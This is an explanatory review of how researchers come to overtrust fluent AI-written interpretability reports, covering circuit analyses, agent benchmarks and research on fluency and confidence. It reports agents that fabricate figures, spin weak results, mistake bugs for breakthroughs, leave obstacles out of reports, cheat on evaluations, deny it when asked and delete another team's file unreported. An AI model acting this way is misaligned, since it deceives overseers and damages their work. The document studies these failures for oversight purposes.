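# Researcher overreliance on fluent AI-written interpretability reports

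## What AI-written interpretability reports are and what counts as relying on them too much

In an AI-written interpretability report, an AI system describes experiments it ran on the inside of a neural network. The central claims are usually mechanism claims, which attribute a particular job in producing some behaviour to a named part of the network. A human researcher reads the report and decides whether to believe a claim, build on it or check it. Overreliance means being more confident in a claim than the evidence and any checks so far can justify.

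The wider field is mechanistic interpretability, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. People design a network's training procedure but not the method the trained network uses, so researchers have to work out that method by experiment. Many do this for safety, hoping to catch problems, such as deception, that tests of outward behaviour miss. A wrong claim can therefore do serious harm, and the survey counts false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks that interpretability itself brings.

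### One small behaviour, explained

The unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences like this, GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how the model does this in *Interpretability in the Wild*, and their explanation has since become a standard test case.

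A model of this kind splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones; GPT-2 small has 144 of them. The MLP layer then transforms the information at each token separately. Every component adds its output to a running total at each token, called the residual stream, and later components take their input from it. The model converts the final total at the last token into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A circuit is the set of components that together carry out one behaviour.

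A simple way to solve the Mary and John task is to list the names, remove the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads that does roughly this. Duplicate-token heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has appeared before, and where. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name-mover heads away from "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name into the prediction. Four more classes of head support this process, work against it or take over when part of it fails.

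Some of the evidence for such an account is observational. An attention pattern shows how heavily a head draws on each earlier token, and the name movers place on average 0.59 of their attention on the right name. The logit lens converts activity from the middle of the model straight into scores for words, as if the model ended there, which shows which words that activity scores highest. These observations don't establish what produces the model's answer, because a head may draw on "Mary" and give "Mary" a high score while the answer comes from somewhere else.

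To find out what a component causes, researchers change it. Ablation switches the component off, and the crudest way to do this is to set its output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, perhaps because later components depend on a typical level of activity, so they replaced the component's output with its average over similar sentences that had three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is which but keeps the grammar. In activation patching, a more targeted method, the researcher runs the model on two different sentences, copies one component's activity from the second run into the first, and measures how much the prediction changes.

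Even these causal interventions can mislead. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the gap between the scores of the two names shrank by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. Anyone who saw only that number would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. The paper also lists checks that the team skipped for lack of time and reports that the circuit failed the hardest of the team's own completeness tests, so readers can see the limits of the evidence.

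### What a research agent receives and what it returns

A research agent is a language model that plans experiments, runs code and writes up the results with little human help. People give agents different amounts of direction at the start. *You and Your Research Agent*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire about its own practice, describes an open-ended case. The staff gave their agent, Scribe, example code for loading a genomics model, a tool that splits the model's activity into simpler features, the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and an instruction to find interesting features. Scribe returned several features and a figure, and one of the features matched one that human researchers had already found. Scribe usually produces a notebook, which is a single file containing the code, results, figures and a running commentary.

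Other systems start with a circuit that people have already located and have an agent explain what each component does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, HyVE, which works through the circuit one component at a time. It plans how to observe the component, writes and runs the code, and proposes a hypothesis. It then plans an intervention, states in advance what result would support or refute the hypothesis, and carries out the intervention. If the hypothesis is refuted, HyVE treats it as ruled out in the next round. At the end, it describes each component's role and summarizes what the whole circuit does.

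*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that receives 20 example sentences, a component to analyse, and access to attention patterns, the logit lens and activation patching. The agent is told that observational experiments alone are insufficient and that it must use patching. On average, it made 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component.

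In one published run, the agent studied a name-mover head from the Mary and John circuit. It noted that the head put more than 0.8 of its attention on the person who was not doing the giving. It listed five hypotheses and wrote new sentences to distinguish them, using other verbs, swapped names and a third person. Its final report calls the head a "human recipient identification" mechanism and cites an intervention that lowered the probability of the right name by 0.08 to 0.16. This is recognisably the 2022 finding, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model behind the agent, Claude Opus 4.1, could also recite the published circuit from memory. The report then adds that the specialisation "makes evolutionary sense". None of the agent's tools could test that claim, yet the report presents it in the same tone as the measurements.

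More ambitious systems also choose the question. In *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a person describes a topic, and separate agents form hypotheses, run experiments from a library of 32 methods, verify the results and revise. In one case study, the system zeroed a single attention head in Pythia-1B, a small research model. The model's accuracy at reporting what another person believes fell from 0.86 to 0.34, while its general ability to predict text hardly changed. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents the AI Scientist, which also writes a complete manuscript and reviews it. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports on a twelve-week experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, most of them about training or probing language models.

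Goodfire states that "human verification is the main bottleneck to scaling experiments" with agents. Tan (2025) also places the bottleneck in reviewing and trusting agents in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on a system for checking them. Both judgements come from people who build these tools, and they are consistent with the fact that agents can run overnight and several can run at once. Goodfire is fairly unconcerned about the backlog because researchers can continue related work while an experiment awaits review. That reasoning holds only if nobody treats the unreviewed result as established, and Goodfire itself finds that its agents tend to describe their own results optimistically.

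### Reliance, trust and delegation

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behavior, in which people adopt a system's output when it is wrong or hand it a decision when they should not. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party because one expects well of it. Trust and overreliance often occur together, but not always. A researcher who distrusts agents may still paste an agent's claim into a paper to meet a deadline, and one who trusts them may still rerun every experiment. Asking readers how much they trust a report therefore does not reveal how they will use it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, is one way trust can lead to reliance.

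For research, it makes sense to define overreliance slightly more broadly than Ibrahim and colleagues do. A reader who accepts a mechanism claim after only glancing at the diagram has relied on the report too much, even if the claim happens to be true, and the same habit will lead them to accept a false claim another time. Experiments seldom detect this because they usually score a judgement by whether the claim was right.

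It can be reasonable to accept a result without retracing every step. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents devise training methods against faults such as deception and flattery, and used public benchmarks to judge whether each method worked. They then tested the methods on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for. Someone who accepts such a result is relying on the benchmarks, and the agent cannot raise the score by writing well. Benchmarks can be poor measures, but they provide a check that is independent of the report. Unit tests, small programs that fail when the code is wrong, provide a similar check for software, but Goodfire points out that research conclusions have no equivalent. Accepting an agent's claim about a mechanism becomes justified when somebody supplies an independent check, for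 instance by rerunning the decisive intervention.

The opposite failure is underreliance, or disuse. People sometimes ignore accurate advice from a machine, especially after they have seen it make a mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. A laboratory that discarded every agent-written report would avoid the false claims in them but also lose the sound work. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting right claims and rejecting wrong ones. In the research agenda *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez argues that an explanation has failed if it leads people to trust a wrong answer, even if they are satisfied with it, and that explanations should be judged by whether they help experts catch errors.

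### Counting the errors

The wrong-claim acceptance rate is the share of wrong claims that readers accept. False trust is the share of accepted claims that are wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) defined false trust this way in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, where they tested high-school graduates on AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems. The same formula applies to interpretability researchers, but their rates may differ from those of the graduates.

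In an invented example, a reader judges 100 mechanism claims, of which 70 are right and 30 wrong. From plainly written reports, the reader accepts 65 of the right claims and 18 of the wrong ones. The wrong-claim acceptance rate is 18/30, or 60%, and false trust, the share of accepted claims that are wrong, is 18/83, or about 22%. When more polished reports present the same claims with the same evidence, the reader accepts 69 right claims and 27 wrong ones. The wrong-claim acceptance rate rises to 27/30, or 90%, and false trust rises to 27/96, or about 28%.

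| Invented reader | Right claims accepted (of 70) | Wrong claims accepted (of 30) | Wrong-claim acceptance rate | False trust | Correct judgements (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain reports | 65 | 18 | 60% | 22% | 77 |
| A, polished reports | 69 | 27 | 90% | 28% | 72 |
| Accepts everything | 70 | 30 | 100% | 30% | 70 |
| Accepts a single right claim | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 31 |

A correct judgement is either a right claim accepted or a wrong one rejected. A makes 65 + 12 = 77 correct judgements with the plain reports and 69 + 3 = 72 with the polished ones. Polish leads A to accept four more right claims, but also nine more wrong ones. A study that counted only the right claims accepted would record an improvement. Even the total of 72 makes the polished reports look better than they are if believing a false account of a model does more damage than doubting a true one, as is likely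 in safety work.

The last two rows of the table show why no single ratio is enough. Palod and colleagues observe that rejecting everything minimizes false trust but helps nobody. The reader in the last row accepts one sound claim and rejects the rest, and so gets perfect scores on both ratios despite being wrong about 69 claims out of 100.

The wrong-claim acceptance rate measures how well a reader filters out errors, whereas false trust is the share of accepted claims that are wrong, so it also depends on how many wrong claims the reader was given. If half of the 100 claims were wrong, and A still accepted 93% of right claims and 60% of wrong ones, false trust would rise from 22% to about 39%. Palod and colleagues deliberately made half of their AI answers wrong, so their false-trust figures do not transfer directly to a laboratory whose agents err more or less often.

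Calculating either ratio requires knowing which claims are wrong, and in live interpretability research that is usually not yet known. Khan and colleagues avoid this problem by using 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, so the true role of each of 163 components is known. They use these circuits to grade agents, and the same circuits could be used to grade the people who read the agents' reports.

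## How a report comes to claim more than its experiments showed

Khan and colleagues built their 84 test circuits to grade an agent's final answers, but they also examined the work that led to those answers. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, forms a hypothesis, designs a test, runs it and writes up the result. An error at any of these steps may not show in the finished description.

### Grading an agent when the answer is known

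The known programs behind the circuits do jobs such as counting, sorting and matching. For their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, Khan and colleagues used these programs to give each of the 163 components a one-sentence description of what it does and one of five tags. An "indicator", for example, detects a property of a single token, and an "aggregator" combines many positions into one quantity, such as a count. The agent receives a list of the components and a few example inputs and outputs. It has to tag and describe each component and then identify the task the whole circuit performs.

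Two language models graded each description as wrong (0), partly correct (0.5) or correct (1), and the lower grade counted. They graded the task descriptions only as right or wrong. Two graduate students graded a sample by hand without knowing which model had written what, and their grades largely matched. The students also rated the agents' planned tests for 17 of the components. A plan scored 0 if it did not test the hypothesis, 1 if it did so indirectly or incompletely, and 2 if it did so directly.

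| Model running HyVE | Right tags | Description score (0–1) | Right tasks | Code that ran without error | Soundness of planned tests (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

The tag scores overstate the agents' ability. Three of the five tags apply only to MLP layers and the other two only to attention heads. Someone who ran no experiments and gave every MLP the most common MLP tag and every head the most common head tag would get 104 of the 163 right, or 64%. Qwen-3-Coder, a fairly small open-weight model, got 67%. The descriptions are a harder test and much closer to what the reader of a report sees, and no model averaged above 0.59 on them. A partly correct description gets the main role right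 but is vague or incomplete, or adds a false detail about how the component works.

### A test that covers half the claim

The three commercial models' hypotheses almost always followed from their observations. One of the paper's authors checked the hypotheses for the same 17 components and found that, for each of these models, 16 followed fully from what the model had observed. For Qwen-3-Coder, 7 did, and the other 10 added details that its observations did not support.

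One of the circuits labels each word of a message as spam or not spam, and its first MLP layer detects the spam keywords one at a time. An agent studying this layer observed strong, steady activity at every position, most of it from a small set of neurons. It hypothesised that the layer detects position-specific spam patterns by aggregating features from previous tokens. None of its observations concerned previous tokens, and an MLP layer works on each token separately, so it cannot aggregate features across tokens itself.

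The agent planned to patch the layer's activity at the spam words, switch off one neuron and look for a drop in performance. A drop would be good evidence that the layer helps detect spam. But performance would drop whether or not the layer used anything from earlier words, so the test would not check that half of the claim. An agent could run the test, get the predicted result and truthfully write that a causal intervention had supported its hypothesis. A reader would naturally take this as support for the whole claim.

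A second circuit shows that the untested half of a claim can be false. At each position, the circuit outputs the fraction of letters so far that are x's. An attention head in the second layer computes this by averaging a yes-or-no signal evenly over the earlier positions. One agent correctly described the head as computing a running fraction, but added that it "attends preferentially to 'x' positions", which would make it overestimate the fraction. An agent proposed testing this head by replacing its output with an average value and seeing whether the model's answers changed, but they would change whether the head attended evenly or favored x's.

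GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged closer to 1 than to 2, which means many of their tests were indirect or incomplete. The two raters agreed only loosely on soundness, so the exact ranking deserves little weight. Their disagreement also shows that even people with the hypothesis and the plan side by side found it hard to say whether the plan tested the hypothesis.

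### What becomes of a failed test

Only about half of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code succeeded, so it often could not carry out its well-planned tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran almost everything, but its tests were weaker. Most of the errors were mundane: arrays of the wrong shape, misused library functions, and positions off by one because of the marker that opens each sequence. These figures count only crashes, not code that runs but measures the wrong thing.

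HyVE allows the agent five attempts to run code at each stage, after which the agent must reach a conclusion from whatever it has. At this point, HyVE instructs the agent to reject the hypothesis if the result is ambiguous. The agent can then try another hypothesis, up to three in all. If none is supported, HyVE keeps the most recent one as a "tentative explanation" and moves on to the next component.

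The write-up does not preserve this caution. Khan and colleagues published their prompts, and the one for tagging and describing components describes the hypotheses to the model as "validated". The prompt for the final summary begins by saying that all components "have been validated and classified". The required output has fields for the tag and a one-sentence description, but none for recording that the code had crashed five times. Judging by these prompts, a hypothesis that never passed a test reaches the reader in the same form as one that did. This can happen without anyone exaggerating, because the software drops the word "tentative" between two stages. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping incomplete and failed experiments visible for human review.

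### The right answer without the experiment

HyVE at least requires an attempt at a causal test. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, to see what an agent does without that requirement. Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, as one version of HyVE did, and received the same information, but it had no set procedure to follow.

Claude Code carried out a causal intervention in 15 of the 31 cases and relied on observational evidence alone in 12. In the other 4, it worked out the task from the examples and never loaded the model whose internals it was supposed to explain. Yet Claude Code and HyVE were equally accurate (0.767) at identifying what each circuit does.

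The examples help explain the tie. In one task, the input 2, 4, 6 gives the output 6, 12, 18. It is easy to guess from this that the circuit multiplies each number by the length of the list, without knowing which component computes the length. HyVE benefits from the same shortcut because its summary prompt gives the examples priority over any mechanisms the model has found that conflict with them. But HyVE did better than Claude Code on the tags and descriptions of individual components, where guessing from examples helps less.

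This is a problem for a reader who has only the text. The obvious check is whether an explanation fits what the model does, and the agent that ran interventions and the agent that skipped them would have passed it equally often. The comparison covers one model on small artificial circuits, so there is no reason to expect the same proportion, 16 cases in 31, elsewhere. But the temptation to skip interventions should be at least as strong when the agent already partly understands a well-known behaviour.

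Removing the testing stage from HyVE gave a similar result. When the first hypothesis went straight to the write-up, the share of tasks answered correctly fell from 83% to 69% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 75% to 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For GPT-5.4, which had trouble running its tests anyway, the share fell only from 63% to 60%. Testing helps, but most of the untested accounts from these three models were still right, so a correct account is poor evidence that anyone tested it. Khan and colleagues hold that even a correct first guess needs a causal test before anyone accepts it as a mechanism.

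### Signals that look like causes

The harm from relying on observation depends on how often observation misleads, which may not be very often in the artificial circuits. Khan and colleagues therefore also tried HyVE on Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model from Meta, and on a circuit that the model uses to add three numbers.

The team chose ten components and worked out the role of each with their own interventions, using 99 sums that the model always got right. Five attention heads carry the three numbers to the end of the sum, some of them only as backups. One MLP layer does useful intermediate work. The team deliberately included the other four because they look important but hardly matter. For instance, switching off the model's last MLP layer lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99%. An observer could reasonably think this layer writes the answer, because the logit lens places the right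 answer among its top five candidates for 57% of the sums.

Three people graded the descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight of the ten components right and two partly right, and GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro got one right, two partly right and seven wrong, mostly because it treated attention patterns and logit-lens readings as proof of a causal role. On the benchmark, Gemini had identified tasks better than the other three models. Ten components in one circuit are too few to rank models, but they do show that a good score on tidy circuits may not carry over to a real one.

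One head's attention pattern fitted two hypotheses, and Claude had to run experiments to choose between them. Claude first hypothesised that the head was the main carrier of the third number, but dropped this hypothesis when switching the head off caused no loss of accuracy. It then proposed that the head was a backup. When it switched the head off together with the two stronger heads that do the same job, accuracy fell further.

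### Answers from memory

An agent may also have memorized the answer before it starts. Haklay and colleagues compared their agent's explanations with human ones for six published circuit analyses. One of these was the Mary and John circuit, which Claude Opus 4.1 could recite from memory, including individual heads by layer and number.

While working as an agent on the same circuit, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task. Most of its explanations did not use the paper's terms either. For example, it called the name-mover head a "human recipient identification" mechanism. Its account also differed from the published one in places, as an independent rediscovery would. A reader who suspected copying and searched for the paper's vocabulary would have found very little. Haklay and colleagues remark that such memorisation is easy to miss without a specific test.

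To learn how far the agent relied on its experiments, researchers shuffled the numbers that each tool returned and mixed them with the original results in different proportions. An agent working purely from memory should do about as well with shuffled numbers as with real ones. This agent's accuracy barely changed until the shuffled share passed 70%, then dropped steeply.

The drop rules out memory as the whole explanation. The flat part is ambiguous, because the agent might have filled the gaps from memory or might still have seen the true pattern through the noise. For example, if a head puts 90% of its attention on the right name in every sentence, that name still receives at least 36% in a mixture that is 60% noise. If the shuffle differs from sentence to sentence, the false peaks move around while the true one stays on the right name, so an agent that compares 20 sentences could pick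 it out. The agent therefore used its evidence to some extent, but nobody can say how much of any explanation came from the experiments that the report cites.

For a different circuit, which tracks which object is in which box, Claude said it did not know the published findings, but it often guessed a broadly similar mechanism. Well-studied behaviours have only a few plausible explanations, so an informed guess can be close to correct. This may be one reason the agent, with its 14 tool calls per component, matched the human accounts only about as well as a single pass by the same model over a fixed set of results. A long list of experiments in a report is not in itself a reason to expect a more accurate conclusion.

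Some of the disagreements between the agent and the published accounts came from errors in the accounts. Human researchers had described one head in the small model Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent did not find that pattern consistently. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary text passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. In the box-tracking circuit, the original paper labeled about 40 heads as fetching the right object, but several of them did not behave that way on 500 examples. Human researchers also apply labels too broadly, and an agent that simply agreed with the literature would have scored higher in these cases despite being wrong.

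### Optimistic write-ups

The errors so far don't necessarily favour the agent's own hypothesis, but the optimism that Goodfire finds in its agents' reports always makes a result look better. This optimism takes three forms.

One cause is shortcutting, in which an agent that cannot finish the job substitutes something that looks like the result. An agent might invent synthetic data when a bug stops it from producing the real figures. Goodfire describes an agent that could not download a dataset and decided to draw "the final log-linear trend that we'd expect to see". The agent explained the substitution in its working log, but someone who sees only the figure cannot tell that it isn't based on measurements.

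Goodfire calls the second form p-hacking. The term normally means trying many analyses until one happens to pass a test of statistical significance, but Goodfire uses it more loosely for agents that put a positive spin on a negative result. One agent described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal". F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that the classifier flags. If half of all cases are real, flipping a coin gives an F1 of about 0.5, and flagging everything gives 0.67. In another example, the final write-up emphasises the one input out of 100 that gave a positive result. Each number in such a report may be accurate, so the fault is hard to catch without seeing the results for the other 99 inputs.

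In the third form, "eureka"-ing, an agent mistakes a bug for a breakthrough. For example, it might make an error that produces 100% accuracy and report the figure at face value, whereas an experienced researcher would look for the mistake. A research agent has no unit tests to rely on, so, as Goodfire notes, it has to judge for itself when a result is too good to be true and when to accept that there is nothing to find.

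Goodfire's post gives examples but no counts, so it cannot show how common these problems are. Still, it is direct evidence from interpretability work, and it comes from a company that has good reason to view its own agents favorably.

### Explanations written for a score

Some automated explanations involve no agent. Delphi, a program from the research group EleutherAI, explains the features that a sparse autoencoder (a tool for splitting a model's activity into simpler parts) finds in a model. It prompts a language model to describe the pattern in passages of text where a feature is active. In an autumn 2025 project, Parkhamchuk and Payne manually checked Delphi's explanations of the first 50 features in one layer of Google's Gemma 2 and judged that 19 (38%) had failed.

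Only 2 of the 19 explanations were factually wrong, so the 38% is not an error rate in the ordinary sense. One of the two described a feature as detecting "short substrings" when it responds to tokens that end in "u". Three more were unclear or too long. Seven were too broad or too narrow. The other seven described the text that activates the feature, although the feature seemed mainly to influence the next word. The last two groups, 14 of the 50 explanations, fitted the examples that the model had seen but misjudged how far the pattern extends or what the feature is for. A reader who looked at the same examples would probably have agreed with these explanations.

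Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent that could test its hypotheses and change a feature's activity to see the effect. It produced better explanations for some of the features that Delphi had got wrong, but its average score over 27 features was no higher, at 81.6% against Delphi's 83.8%. The scoring seems to have been part of the problem. A language model predicts from the explanation where the feature will be active, and the agent could see the resulting score as it worked. In one run it tested four theories over five rounds, then reworded its explanation 45 times for a gain of 2% without investigating further. It seldom used the tool for changing a feature's activity, because causal findings did not raise the score. In several runs it reached a correct explanation and then made it worse by refining it.

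Human experts scored lower still. They described one feature as responding to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". This description scored 59% at predicting which passages activate the feature, whereas Delphi's answer, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human explanations better, although by criteria they set themselves. If they are right, an agent that works towards this score learns to leave out the qualifications readers need to see where an explanation stops applying.

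Wrong explanations can be well written. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) studied older models' explanations of the decisions made by a program managing electricity supply. They found fluent prose in every failure they observed, but they did not test whether it misled human readers.

### Newer models

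These rates are for the models the researchers tested, most of which have since been replaced by stronger ones. The evidence on newer models comes from office, coding and security tasks and covers two related faults, cheating and failing to mention obstacles. It does not measure how well claims about mechanisms match the experiments behind them.

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Such omissions are the fault that matters most in a research report, because readers need to know about a missing file or a crashed intervention and cannot infer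 it from the text.

Asking the agent afterwards may not help much. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that all five models in a set of cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts going outside the scope of a task, or doing something the rules explicitly forbid, as cheating. The institute used another language model to search the records for such behaviour, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because that model can miss cases.

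How often an agent cheats now depends heavily on which model a laboratory uses. Gray Swan, a safety-testing company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

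GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the 20 models that Gray Swan tested, but it is also one of the two models that OpenAI found leaving obstacles out of their reports more often than before. An agent can follow every rule and still write an incomplete report. The agent that planned half a test for the spam circuit broke no rule, so a cheating benchmark would not have flagged it.

Low rates of misbehaviour are also harder to interpret when a model can detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had early access to GPT-6 Astra and found that it often showed such awareness. Transformer reported Apollo's conclusion that the model's low rates "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment in either direction.

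## Why good prose, confidence and clean diagrams are taken as evidence

Readers of an agent's report learn about a crashed intervention or a half-finished test only if the agent mentions it, but they can see how fluent, confident, long and technical the text is and how tidy the diagrams look. Psychologists study the influence of such cues by varying only how a claim is presented. Most of their volunteers have been students or members of the public judging trivia and exam questions. In the experiments closest to interpretability research, data scientists read plots about a model they had not built.

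### Prose that is easy to read

Processing fluency is how easy something is to read and take in. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) separated fluency from content by varying the colour of text. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Statements in blue and red were easy to read, while those in green, yellow and light blue were harder. The students judged a statement true more often when its colour was easy to read, although the colour had no bearing on where a city is.

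The effect was small. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2015) puts it at d = 0.13, about an eighth of a standard deviation. The paper also lists later experiments on ease of reading, with effects from 0.12 to 1.65. With a range that wide, either the details of the set-up matter a great deal or some of the results are flukes.

Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tried to reproduce the effect in two online studies but found that colour contrast made no difference to what people believed. Participants did read the high-contrast statements faster, so the text was easier to process. After pooling their data with data from the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

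Polished prose may have an effect even if colour doesn't, because colour is only one source of fluency. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) also lists fonts, handwriting, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent, all of which affect how easily people make out the words. Good prose also makes the argument easier to follow, which could save the reader of a circuit analysis far more effort than darker blue text would.

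Repetition also makes a statement easier to take in, and the evidence for its effect on perceived truth is much stronger. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People rated statements as truer when they had encountered them before. After a correction for the inflated results of small studies, the effect was 0.37 on a scale similar to d, although it varied a lot between studies. A research report usually gives its main claim in both the summary and the body, and perhaps again under a figure. Illusory truth experiments typically mix old and new statements in one list, so it is unclear how much repetition within a single document would make a claim seem truer.

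In the *Peer Review File* (2026) for that meta-analysis, one reviewer warns against concluding that repetition is a stronger kind of fluency than legibility. The studies did not match the two for how easy the text feels, so the comparison applies only to the colours and repetitions that the experimenters chose. Likewise, the weak results for colour do not limit how large an effect good writing could have, but they do not show that it has one.

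### Sounding sure and going on longer

The evidence on confidence and length comes from experiments with language models. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 American adults exam or trivia questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. These models are now old, and they were right on 50% to 63% of the questions used.

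To measure how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, the team calculated how often a randomly picked right answer had received a higher probability than a randomly picked wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities, which participants did not see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. Those probabilities were a fairly good guide to which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed very little of that doubt.

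In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of stated confidence with three lengths. Each explanation opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", or similar words, and the shortest versions gave only this opening and the answer. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest version had nine. Participants' confidence rose with each increase in stated confidence and in length, but longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the team's statistical test supported there being no difference.

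These participants knew little about the exam subjects. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's rejected answers were right 39% of the time. An interpretability researcher should be much better at spotting a bad argument about attention heads. That advantage is smaller when a report describes a component nobody has studied, because the researcher has no prior knowledge of the right answer.

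Scoring trust by whether the answer is correct also misses errors in the explanation. One sample question is about what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. The model correctly answers "velocity", but one of the confident explanations adds that velocity is conserved in collisions, which is false (momentum is conserved). A participant who trusted this answer was right to do so by the study's measure. In an interpretability report, the explanation is the claim, so a reader who was equally trusting would accept a false mechanism.

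Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) includes a table of reliance rates for different introductory phrases.

| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
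| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every percentage in the table is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. The order of neighbouring phrases therefore means little, but the gap between the hedged and confident phrases is too wide to be due to chance.

Scientific writing mostly uses impersonal hedges, such as an agent's statement in a report that "the role of this head remains unclear". These may do less than first-person hedges to make readers cautious. Kim and colleagues, in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its responses began with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and gave more accurate answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had smaller effects in the same direction, and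 these were not statistically significant.

Trusting a confident tone is sensible if the tone depends on the evidence. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by reanalyzing only the cases in their data where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model assigned a low probability. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in those cases. In HyVE, the agent that Khan and colleagues tested on known circuits, the tone does not depend on the evidence when the prompts turn a "tentative explanation" into a "validated" one, so a reader who trusts that wording will be misled.

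### Technical detail and pictures

Technical language can make a poor explanation more satisfying even when it adds nothing to the argument. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues gave people short explanations of psychological findings. Some were sound and others merely restated the finding. Half included a remark about the brain that had no bearing on the logic. The remark made explanations, especially the bad ones, more satisfying to members of the public and students on a neuroscience course, but not to neuroscience experts.

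Interpretability reports can contain circular explanations too. Saying that a head attends to the recipient of a gift because it performs "recipient identification" only restates the observation. Adding the head's layer and number and a mention of the residual stream makes the sentence look more like an account of a mechanism. Weisberg's results suggest that specialists would notice the circularity and that newcomers often would not. Many people who need to act on interpretability findings, such as managers deciding whether to release a model, are not specialists.

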